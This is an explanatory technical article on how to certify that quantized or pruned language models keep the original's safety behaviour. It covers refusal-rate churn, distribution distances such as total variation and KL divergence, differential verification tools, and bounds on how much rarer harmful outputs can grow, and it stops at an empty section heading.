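# Preserving safety properties versus preserving all behavior when language models are compressed

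## Compressed language models and what a safety certificate says about them

A compressed language model is a smaller copy of an existing one. Developers usually release a language model with 16 bits for each of its billions of numbers. They or someone else then shrink it so that it fits on a laptop or phone, or costs less to run on a server. The copy takes the same prompts and gives broadly similar answers, but its numbers are different and some of its answers change.

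A safety certificate for such a copy consists of a condition, for example that the copy still refuses harmful requests, and a proof or statistical test showing that the copy meets it. To certify that two models are close, a tester has to declare a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then show that the true difference lies within it. A test that finds no significant difference from the original is not enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of equivalence claims in compression research, points out that such a result often means only that the test had too few prompts to detect a difference.

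### From a prompt to a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. The model then reads the prompt together with that token and computes a fresh set of probabilities. This continues until the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a method for putting bounds on how likely a model is to respond badly, start from this formula, where p is the prompt and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the response:

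P(response | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent from chemicals on sale to the public. The model might open with "I" with probability 0.8, continue with "can't" with probability 0.9 and "help" with probability 0.9, and stop there with probability 0.5. The response "I can't help" then has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.32. The remaining 0.68 is spread over other responses, most of which may be refusals in different words, and a few of which may not be refusals.

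A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over all complete responses, called the response distribution. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all, and a tester who samples fifty will probably miss one that occurs once in ten thousand. Many studies avoid sampling by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so gives each prompt one fixed response. This makes a test repeatable, but it covers only one of the possible responses to each prompt, while most deployed models sample.

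### What quantization and pruning change

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that the model uses in every step of its calculation. Quantization stores them with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so a 4-bit quantizer rounds each weight to one of sixteen. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the quantized model takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable. In Kaya's standard builds, the sixteen values differ between groups of 64 weights because each group has its own scale. Storing the scales brings the total storage to 4.5 bits per weight.

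Labels such as "4-bit" are also imprecise because many quantizers keep the parts of the model they treat as sensitive at higher precision. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files and found that a "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B used 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build used 2.8. Some methods, including the widely used GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample text through the model and use the results to decide how to round. Two copies with the same label can therefore contain quite different rounding errors.

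Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them, as quantization does. It may set individual weights to zero or cut out whole rows, columns or layers. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, tested mathematical reasoning on pruned models with half their weights removed and quantized models with 4-bit weights. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes other ways to make a model smaller. Low-rank methods replace a large table of weights with the product of smaller ones, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.

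Quantization and pruning change the probabilities a model assigns to tokens at each step, but not the prompt or the rule for picking tokens. The most probable token usually stays the same. It changes where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and because the model reads its own output, one changed token can lead to a different response. The size of the effect varies widely. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies with their 19 originals. Simple rounding to 8 bits left the probabilities close to the original ones, whereas simple rounding to 2 bits changed the most probable token at 94 to 100 percent of positions.

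### An evaluated original and an unchecked copy

Evaluators usually test the safety of the original model, but people often use a compressed copy. According to Kaya, the usual situation for chat models on phones and laptops is that a third party makes a 4-bit build with a single command, somebody may check its capabilities, and users trust that it still refuses what the original refused.

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide measurement that found more than 320,000 publicly reachable self-hosted language model services, about half of them running Ollama, a program that downloads and runs quantized models. Registry operators and volunteers produce the quantized files, and none of the registries that Patodiya examined documented a functional test of them. Patodiya tested all 305 eligible files from 15 model lines in Ollama's official library. Seven solved at most 6 of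 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision builds of the same models worked. Patodiya could rebuild five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched the rebuilds exactly, so nobody had corrupted them. The quantization recipe did not work for those models at that bit width. For one of them, using sample text to guide the rounding raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three quantization levels, with the same weights and mix of bit widths.

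Users will notice if a programming assistant can no longer program, but lost refusals are harder to spot, particularly if the text still reads well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized builds of six models and found nine in which a standard text-quality score held steady or rose while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Someone who checked safety only when quality looked suspicious would probably have approved those nine.

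OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to run with 4-bit weights in most of their layers and evaluated that same version, but this is not the norm. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact tested, so evaluators should record its precision and configuration. A safety certificate has the same limit. It has to identify the compressed copy it covers, including the compression method, bit width and software, because "the 4-bit version" could refer to many different files.

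### What has to survive, and by what standard

Anyone who writes a certificate for a copy has to decide what the copy must preserve. In the nerve-agent example, suppose the original answers "I can't help with that" and the copy answers "These substances kill people, and I won't explain how to make one." The two answers are equally safe, though they have almost no wording in common. Now suppose both models write the same long refusal, except that where the original mentions "controlled chemicals" in passing, the copy names the one ingredient the user was missing. The copy has revealed the dangerous detail even though its answer matches the original almost word for word.

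One option is to require behavioral equivalence, meaning that the compressed model must give the same outputs as the original, or output distributions within a stated distance of the original's. The other is to require a safety property, a condition such as "refuses this request" that a response can meet in many wordings. Checking a property requires a procedure for deciding whether a response meets the condition, and this is often done with another language model.

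There is a good case for equivalence. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, so its distance from the original matters as well as its test scores. Some systems also depend on exact agreement, and Felicio cites cached outputs and regression tests between model versions as examples. Full equivalence also covers behavior that nobody thought to list, while a property certificate covers only the properties it names. In Ferrara's experiments, builds of Qwen3.6-27B compressed to as little as about one bit per weight still refused 98 percent of directly harmful requests, but around a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions contained a stereotype, which a certificate about refusal would not cover.

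Even very mild compression violates equivalence when the requirement is identical text. Kaya compared 8-bit builds of three small chat models with their originals on 562 harmful requests, using greedy decoding and supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to make refusal harder. The builds assigned almost the same likelihood to reference text as the originals did, but only 8, 35 and 7 percent of their replies matched the originals' token for token. Random variation between runs did not cause the differences, because when Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the original weights in two of the models, every one came out identical. A requirement of identical text would reject all three builds, though none of them showed a significant change in how often it produced harmful content.

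The other decision is whether the guarantee is relative or absolute. A relative guarantee limits how much worse the copy is than the original, while an absolute one limits the copy's failure rate regardless of the original's.

| What must survive | Compared with the original | Compared with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | For every prompt, the copy's response distribution lies within a stated distance of the original's | No such certificate: "the same outputs" has no meaning without a second model |
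| A named property | The copy's refusal rate on harmful requests is at most 5 points below the original's | The copy complies with at most 1 percent of harmful requests |

A safety certificate can show that a compressed model behaves like the original in all respects, that it matches the original on a safety property, or that it meets a fixed safety threshold on its own. Working examples of the last two exist. Kaya treats a compressed model as equivalent to the original in its rate of harmful replies if the data place the difference within 5 percentage points in either direction. Wadhwa and colleagues set a threshold for a single prompt and classify the prompt as safe if the probability of an acceptable response provably reaches it, without comparing the model with another.

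A copy can pass one standard and fail the other. If the original complies with 30 percent of harmful requests and the copy with 31 percent, the copy is barely worse but fails any threshold a cautious developer would set. If the original complies with 0.1 percent and the copy with 2 percent, the copy meets a 5 percent threshold even though it complies twenty times as often. Ferrara's stereotype figures show the first pattern in real data. An independent judge model found stereotypes in 23.8, 26.7 and 26.6 percent of answers from three successively smaller builds. By these figures, further compression made little difference, but the rate of stereotyping was high throughout.

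European policy uses both standards, though not specifically for compression. The European Commission's 2025 *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, asks them to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable using criteria they set beforehand. It also relaxes some duties, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. If it later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another one or to meet the full requirements for the dependent model. Any relative guarantee for a compressed copy depends on the original in the same way, so showing that the copy is no worse is of little use if the original turns out to be unsafe.

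### Net change and churn

A relative guarantee about a rate can hold even when many individual answers change. Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests to the original and compressed models and records whether each one refuses.

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Original complies | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Both models refuse 90 requests, so the net change, the difference between their refusal rates, is zero. But their verdicts differ on ten requests, five in each direction. The share of requests on which the verdicts differ is called the churn, which here is 10 percent. The net change cannot exceed the churn, and equals it only when every changed verdict goes the same way. The term "churn" is older than compressed chat models, and Felicio traces it to studies of how a model's answers change when developers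 retrain it.

The numbers in the table are invented but realistic. In Kaya's 8-bit comparison, the verdict changed on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of prompts in the three models, while the rate of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Kaya attributes this to many replies being close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so that a tiny disturbance early in the reply can tip them either way.

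Dutta and colleagues had found the same thing in ordinary question answering, where they called the changed answers "flips". Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the original's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two directions roughly balanced, even though a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has only one right option to change to. Their explanation is that wrong answers change more easily, because the leading option is less far ahead of the runner-up. With one 4-bit method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model changed 5.0 percent of its correct answers on the MMLU benchmark and 13.2 percent of its incorrect ones.

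Churn alone is weak evidence of harm. Kübler and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that such flips also occur often in models that nobody has compressed or otherwise optimized. The compliance rate changes only when more verdicts flip in one direction than the other. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, Kaya's standard 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B changed 67 verdicts. In 54 cases the original complied and the compressed model did not, and in 13 the reverse happened, so compliance fell by about 10 percentage points. A 4-bit build of the same model made with different software changed 11.5 percent of verdicts, with no clear net direction.

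An unchanged refusal rate is still not enough for some purposes, because a rate counts every prompt equally. In the table above, the five prompts that the original refused and the copy answers could include the nerve-agent request, while the five that only the copy refuses could all be much less dangerous. A certificate about the overall refusal rate would still hold. A developer who needs the copy to refuse the nerve-agent request has to certify that refusal separately.

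## Certifying that the outputs are the same

A compressed model that behaved exactly like the original would keep its refusals without anyone having to list them, but "the same outputs" can mean several things. A tester can require identical weights, identical text under greedy decoding, next-token probabilities within a stated distance, or only equal benchmark scores. Looser requirements allow much smaller models but also more changes in behavior.

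### Identical weights

Lossless formats shrink a model's weights much as a zip file shrinks a document. Many developers release weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and seven for its digits. Most weights in a trained model are of similar size, so a few of the 256 possible exponents occur very often and most hardly ever occur. A lossless format gives the common exponents short codes and the rare ones long codes. According to Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, the ZipNN format needs about 11 bits per weight instead of 16. The title of the paper that introduced DFloat11, a similar format, gives "70% size", nearly the same ratio.

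A model with 8 billion weights takes up 11 gigabytes at 11 bits per weight, instead of 16, and would take up 4.5 gigabytes at the 4.5 bits of Kaya's standard builds. Software has to unpack the weights before calculating with them, so ZipNN saves storage but does not make the model run faster. DFloat11 unpacks them on the graphics chip as the model runs, so it also saves memory there.

A tester can easily certify a lossless copy by unpacking the file and comparing it with the original bit by bit. If everything matches, the two models are the same. The original used in the comparison has to be the model that the developer evaluated. For example, the ECF8 format saves up to 26.9 percent of memory without loss, but it starts from 8-bit weights. If the developer evaluated a 16-bit model and someone rounded it to 8 bits before applying ECF8, the copy would exactly match the 8-bit model, which nobody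 evaluated.

### Identical text

Quantization and pruning change the weights, so a tester has to compare outputs rather than weights. Under greedy decoding, the tester can check whether the original and compressed models produce the same text. Most of the replies from Kaya's 8-bit builds failed this check. A match shows only that the models agree on that prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can try them all.

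A less strict test compares the models one token at a time. Helcig and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 15 prompts, then fed each answer to a 5.7-bit copy and recorded which token the copy would have picked at every position. The copy picked the same token at 6,407 of 6,531 positions, or 98.1 percent. Helcig and colleagues describe the other 124 choices as minor matters of style, such as synonyms and punctuation. But the copy always read the original's text, so an early difference could not affect later positions, and the test does not show what the copy would have written after choosing a different token. If mismatches were independent, 98.1 percent agreement per token would leave only about one in seven 100-token answers unchanged.

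Greedy text is also a poor measure of how much the probabilities have changed. Suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 percent. A shift of 0.2 points swaps them and changes the greedy text, though a user who samples from the model would not notice. If the leading token instead fell from 95 to 55 percent, that user would notice, but the greedy text would stay the same. Two models can therefore pass a test of greedy text and fail a test of probabilities, or the other way round.

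### Distances between next-token distributions

Suppose that only three tokens can open the reply to a harmful request, and that the two models give them these probabilities:

| First token | Original, p | Copy, q | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| "This" | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. Here that set consists of "This" and "Sure", which together have a probability of 0.20 in the original and 0.24 in the copy, so the distance is 0.04. In general, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

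TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)| = ½ × (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.04

Helcig and colleagues prefer to measure the overlap. Their expected acceptance rate, or EAR, adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and averages this sum over many positions in a text. The name comes from speculative decoding, in which a large model accepts or rejects tokens that a smaller one drafts. At a single position the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance:

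Σ min(p(t), q(t)) = 0.76 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.96 = 1 − TV(p, q)

An overlap of 0.96 means that if the two models shared their random draws in the best possible way, they would pick the same token 96 percent of the time. Two separate runs agree much less often because each makes its own draw. In this example, even two runs of the original model would start with the same token only 66.5 percent of the time.

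KL divergence, the other common measure, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by the original's probability:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)) = 0.0410 − 0.0097 − 0.0235 ≈ 0.008 nats

KL divergence is harder to interpret than total variation. Swapping the two models changes its value, in this example to about 0.009. It also has no upper bound, and it is infinite if the copy gives zero probability to a token that the original might pick. Pinsker's inequality converts it into an upper bound on total variation, TV ≤ √(KL/2), but the bound is loose, giving 0.063 in the example when the true distance is 0.04.

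The choice of measure affects which copies pass. The copy in the table would meet a KL limit of 0.01 but fail an EAR threshold of 0.99. None of these measures depends on what the tokens mean, so probability that moves to "Sure" counts the same as probability that moves to another way of refusing.

### How many bits a close match needs

Helcig and colleagues looked for the smallest copies that still meet a given standard. They call a copy "task-lossless" if it keeps at least 99 percent of the original's average benchmark score, and "distribution-lossless" if its EAR is at least 0.99, a threshold they relaxed to 0.985 for some models. They justify the word "lossless" by noting that most people run these models with random sampling, which makes even the original's scores vary by about 1 percent from run to run.

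The method gives each group of layers its own bit width, from 2 to 8. It uses 512 samples to estimate how much quantizing each group to each width changes the output probabilities, then searches for the lowest average width that meets the target. In Qwen3-8B, the most sensitive parts of the attention layers got 8 bits and the less sensitive feed-forward layers got 4 or 5.

| Model | Bits per weight, task-lossless | Bits per weight, distribution-lossless |
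|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

The figures for Qwen3.5-27B slightly understate the bits per weight, because the average leaves out layers that stay at 16 bits. Matching the distribution took between 1 and 3 more bits per weight than matching the scores, but still far fewer than the 11 bits of a lossless format.

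The number of bits needed to preserve a model's outputs depends partly on how the quantizer places its grid of allowed values. Many quantizers use a symmetric grid centered on zero. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, a symmetric grid has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, and a sixth of it covers values that no weight has. An asymmetric grid covers only the range that the weights occupy. With the same number of bits, the steps of the symmetric grid are wider by a factor γ, the ratio of the two ranges, which here is 2.4 / 2.0 = 1.2. Rounding errors spread roughly evenly within each step, so their variance is the square of the step size divided by 12, and the symmetric grid multiplies it by γ², an increase of 44 percent in this example. In Llama-3.1-8B, asymmetric grids reached an EAR of 0.99 at 5.5 bits per weight, while symmetric ones reached it only at 7.0. The difference hardly showed in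 benchmark scores.

Results for two strong 4-bit methods, QTIP and YAQA, also show how much the standards differ. Helcig and colleagues tested published copies of Llama-3.3-70B made with each method. The copies kept 99.9 and 99.5 percent of the original's average score, respectively, but their EARs were only 0.954 and 0.962.

The difference between distribution-lossless and task-lossless compression can matter in use. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Helcig and colleagues counted the tokens it used on 1,319 school mathematics problems, running each problem three times. The original and the distribution-lossless copy both averaged 2,051 tokens. The task-lossless copy was no less accurate than the original, but it averaged 2,097 tokens, which is 2.2 percent more and too consistent a difference to be chance.

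An EAR of 0.99 falls short of certifying that a copy is equivalent to the original. It is an average, so a copy could reach it by losing 1 percent of the overlap at every position or by disagreeing completely at one position in a hundred. Helcig and colleagues also calculate it from only the original's ten most probable tokens at each position, so it doesn't reflect how a copy redistributes probability among rarer ones. Their benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, so anyone who wants to know how closely a copy matches the original on harmful requests has to measure the distance on those requests.

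### Equal benchmark scores

Equal scores are the weakest form of sameness, because a score reflects only whether each answer was right. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities behind the scores for five models at several levels of quantization. In their setup, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.1 percent on the MMLU knowledge test. A 4-bit build that keeps sensitive parts at higher precision scored 32.2 percent, and one that uses 4 bits throughout scored 32.1 percent. Although the uniform build matched the original's score, its probabilities were four times as far from the original's as the mixed build's were, with total variation distances of 0.221 and 0.055.

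An unchanged score can even come from a model that gives the same answer to every question. In the same experiments, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B answered "true" to every item in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, both before compression and at every level down to 2 bits. No answers changed, and both models' scores stayed at 62.2 percent, the share of questions for which "true" is correct. A tester who looked only at scores and changed answers would have found no damage from 2-bit quantization.

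A model's answers can also change when the measured distance is small. The mixed 4-bit build of Mistral-7B was only 0.009 away from its original on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but 3.3 percent of its answers changed and its score fell by 1.2 points. Qamar and colleagues measured the distance only at the first token after the prompt but scored complete answer options, so the distance and the score cover different parts of the response. They also warn that their distances measure closeness to the original and do not establish safety.

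### Proving a bound on the difference

These measurements cover only the prompts that someone tried. For small neural networks, formal verification can prove a bound on the difference between two networks' outputs for every input in a continuous range, tested or not.

Suppose the original network computes 2.1x and the compressed copy computes 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Analyzing them separately gives output ranges of −2.1 to 2.1 for the original and −2 to 2 for the copy, which allow a difference of up to 4.1. A difference that large would require one network to receive 1 while the other receives −1, but both always get the same input. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

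Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, applied this idea to whole networks. They called the problem differential verification. Their tool pairs each neuron in the original with its counterpart in the copy and carries a bound on the difference from layer to layer. If W and W′ are a layer's weights in the two networks, x is the layer's input in the original and δ is the difference that has built up so far, then the new difference is

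(W − W′)x + W′δ

plus any difference in the constants that the layer adds. Compression changes each weight only a little, so W − W′ is small and the bound starts out tight.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units after each layer, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input could have either sign, the tool has to allow for both cases, which loosens the bound. If the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the input range into smaller ones and tries again on each. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it runs out of time.

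In *ReluDiff* these looser bounds are constants, which discard the connection to the input. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaced them with sloping bounds that keep some of that connection, and added variables for some of the uncertain units so that errors could cancel later. For a tiny network with weights rounded to whole numbers, analyzing the original and rounded networks separately bounded the difference in their outputs between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrowed this range to between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff to between −1.65 and 1.18. On some larger tasks, NeuroDiff was more than 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

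Both studies used the same 49 networks, trained to advise pilots on avoiding collisions, read handwritten digits or recognize human activities from phone sensors. The compression was mild, reducing weights from 32 to 16 bits. Paulsen and colleagues proved 745 of 842 properties with ReluDiff, whereas neither of the two general-purpose verifiers they tried could prove more than 413. Those verifiers could not even prove that a network gives the same outputs as itself. The largest network had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. On this network, when every pixel of a digit image could vary by three of 255 gray levels, ReluDiff succeeded for only 22 of 100 images within its 30-minute limit. With NeuroDiff, Paulsen and Wang could allow up to six levels of variation on the same network.

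For a classifier, people usually care less about exact scores than about whether the two networks choose the same class. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, showed that bounding the difference in scores does not help much to prove that they do. If the original's two leading classes are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change the winner, just as a near-tie between tokens can change greedy text. They therefore required the networks to agree only where the original is confident. This allowed proofs over large parts of the input space instead of small neighborhoods around chosen examples. Their tool, VeryDiff, certified more than four times as many cases of this kind as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

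*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way, by asking for a proof that the outputs differ by at most ε for at least a share γ of the inputs in a region, such as 99.99 percent. Like NeuroDiff, the tool first finds linear bounds on the difference. It then treats the inputs as random and calculates how often those bounds could exceed ε. Earlier methods based this calculation only on the range of the inputs. SimCert also uses the variance of the bounds, which tends to be small when one network is a compressed version of the other. In an illustrative case with identical linear bounds, the new calculation raises the guaranteed share of inputs within the limit from 13.9 to 23.6 percent.

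SimCert can also handle pruned networks, because it replaces missing neurons with zeros so that the layers line up again. Li and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, after pruning 5 percent of it. They varied the brightness of 30 randomly chosen pixels, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel could vary by up to 0.31 in either direction with a proof covering all inputs, and by up to 0.37 with a proof covering 99.99 percent of them. The gain is modest, and any exceptions could be anywhere in the region, which matters because an attacker would search for them rather than choose inputs at random.

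These tools are hard to apply to language models for several reasons. The SimCert classifier, the largest network in these studies, has roughly 23 million weights, and an 8-billion-weight language model is about 350 times as large. More computing power may not be enough to handle models of that size. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, and earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether their outputs are always numerically close. Every known exact method can therefore take exponentially longer as networks grow. Approximate methods such as ReluDiff are faster on many problems, but their errors build up from layer to layer.

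The tools described here handle networks in which fixed weights multiply changing values and the results pass through ReLU units. Language models use the transformer architecture, in which an operation called attention multiplies changing values by each other, and Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Prompts also differ from images as inputs. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no continuous range of prompts between "How do I bake bread?" and "How do I make a nerve agent?" Finally, a proof about a classifier covers one calculation, whereas a language model repeats its calculation for every token, each time using the tokens it has already produced as input.

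Even a perfect verifier might be unable to certify that a 4-bit model is close to the original, because no valid bound can be smaller than the true difference, and at 4 bits that difference is often large. The uniform build of Llama-3.1-8B had a total variation distance of 0.221 averaged over ordinary test questions, so its worst case over all prompts must be at least that large. Proofs of near-equivalence worked for the collision-avoidance networks partly because cutting weights from 32 to 16 bits leaves the outputs almost unchanged.

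### Models that differ from themselves

Identical weights do not guarantee identical text either. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips and programs add the same numbers in different orders, and the order can also change when a server batches several users' requests. The resulting errors are tiny, but they accumulate through the layers. Even under greedy decoding, they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, just as compression can.

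Kübler and colleagues measured this effect in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They ran the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark questions without random sampling, then repeated the test under other conditions and with quantized versions. For each run, they measured how many answers switched between right and wrong.

| What differed from the first run | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same command again | 1.3% |
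| One graphics chip instead of eight | 2.4% |
| An older type of chip | 2.7% |
| Different software to run the model | 2.8% |
| 8-bit weights | 4.5% |
| 8-bit weights and intermediate values | 8.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% |

The changes in the uncompressed model went about equally in both directions, and its overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 percentage points, though on one benchmark it scored 0.53 points higher with the older chips. Differences in the text must have been more common than these figures suggest, since two differently worded answers often get the same score. Reasoning models may vary more because they write much longer responses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* cites 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues that found accuracy differences of up to 9 percent in such models, even though the weights were unchanged.

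A model can repeat its outputs exactly under fixed conditions, as it did when Kaya regenerated replies from the original weights. A certificate that requires identical text therefore has to specify the hardware, software and batch settings as well as the weights, and it no longer applies if the operator changes any of them. A certificate that allows some difference needs a margin larger than the original model's own variation. If Kübler and colleagues had allowed only 1 percent of verdicts to change, the original model would have failed a comparison with itself. The compressed copy and the original also have to run under the same conditions. Otherwise, if 4 percent of verdicts change, a tester cannot tell how much of that came from compression and how much from a difference in chips.

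## What similar outputs do and do not guarantee about safety

A small distance between two models' outputs limits how much their safety can differ. Take one prompt, and let P and Q be the response distributions of the original and compressed models. Let S be the set of all harmful responses to that prompt, so that P(S) and Q(S) are the probabilities that each model responds harmfully. Because the total variation distance is the largest difference on any set of responses, including S,

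|Q(S) − P(S)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The limit holds even if nobody can list or recognize the responses in S. It also applies to any other set of responses, such as the dishonest ones. If the distance is zero, then for every property, including those nobody thought to test, the copy's responses have that property with exactly the same probability as the original's.

The limit also holds when a judge decides which responses are harmful. Qamar and colleagues prove that sorting outputs into categories, even partly at random, cannot increase the total variation distance. It can shrink the distance, because increases in the probability of some outputs can cancel decreases in others within the same category. If the same judge labels both models' responses without knowing which model wrote them, the two harm rates can differ by at most this distance, however unreliable the judge is.

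### Working out the limit

Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt with probability 0.1 percent, and the distance is 0.01. The compressed copy then responds harmfully with probability at most 1.1 percent, which is eleven times the original rate. It would reach that limit if it moved one percentage point of probability from refusals to harmful instructions.

KL divergence can give a tighter limit. Suppose KL(Q ‖ P), which weights each response by the copy's probability, is 0.0002 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(0.0002/2) = 0.01, which leads to 1.1 percent again. But this route discards information. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes cannot increase KL divergence. A tester can therefore merge all responses into two outcomes, harmful and not harmful, and the divergence between those must still be within the limit:

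Q(S) ln(Q(S) / P(S)) + (1 − Q(S)) ln((1 − Q(S)) / (1 − P(S))) ≤ 0.0002

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same inequality to the outcome "solves the mathematics problem". When P(S) is 0.001, the inequality limits Q(S), the copy's harm rate, to about 0.0017, or 0.17 percent. A rate of 1.1 percent would require a divergence of at least 0.016 nats, about 80 times as much. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) shows that this kind of limit is tight, meaning no formula using only the original's rate and the divergence can improve on it.

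### Why rare harms need a ratio bound

A ratio bound limits how many times more likely any response can be under the copy than under the original. Suppose Q(s) ≤ e^0.1 × P(s) for every response s. Summing over the responses in S gives Q(S) ≤ e^0.1 × P(S), so the copy's rate is at most about 1.105 times the original's. A harm rate of 0.1 percent can then rise to at most about 0.11 percent.

The three limits differ most when the harm is rare. This table shows how many harmful responses per million the copy could give under each one:

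| Original | Total variation of 0.01 | KL(Q ‖ P) of 0.0002 | Ratio of e^0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 12,050 | 11,052 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,700 | 1,105 |
| 1 | 10,001 | 63 | 1.1 |

If the total variation distance between the original model and its compressed copy is 0.01, the copy could produce a given kind of harmful output up to 10,000 more times per million responses than the original, however rare that harm was. For example, if the original gives working nerve-agent instructions once in a million responses, the copy could give them once in a hundred.

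KL divergence does better, but its limit falls slowly as the harm becomes rarer. If the original's rate were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the limit would fall only from 63 per million to 13. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015), a paper on finding groups in networks, proves more generally that the limit for very rare events shrinks only with the logarithm of their probability. The limit also depends on the direction of the divergence. Felicio weights by the original's probabilities, as do Helcig and colleagues, so a response that the original almost never gives hardly counts. With 0.0002 nats measured in that direction, the limit for a one-in-a-million harm is 206 per million.

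Ratio bounds are weaker than total variation bounds for common behavior. If the original model complies with half of harmful requests, a ratio bound of e^0.1 allows the compressed copy to comply with up to 55 percent, while a total variation bound of 0.01 allows up to 51 percent.

They are also hard to establish, because they have to hold for every response, including those no tester samples. In the earlier example with three opening tokens, the total variation distance was only 0.04, but the probability of "Sure" rose from 0.05 to 0.08, a ratio of 1.6. Ratios also multiply from token to token. For the probability of a 100-token response to rise by no more than a factor of e^0.1, each token can become only about 0.1 percent more likely on average.

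*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) uses a weaker version, in which the ratio has to hold for all but a small share δ of a model's output. The probability of S is then at most the ratio times the reference model's probability of S, plus δ, because the responses that exceed the ratio have a total probability of at most δ. This limit is useful only if the exceptions are rarer than the harm itself. If δ is one in ten thousand, the limit for a one-in-a-million harm is about 101 per million, nearly all of it from the exceptions.

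An operator can also enforce a ratio while the models run. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method whose simplest form uses two models. It draws a response from one of them at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it, divided by their average. The chance of producing a given response in any one round is therefore the smaller of the two probabilities. If the two models are the original and its compressed version, and the method stops after R rounds, no response can be more than R times as likely as it was under the original. But the operator would have to run the original on every response as well, which defeats the purpose of compressing it.

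### Distances per token and per response

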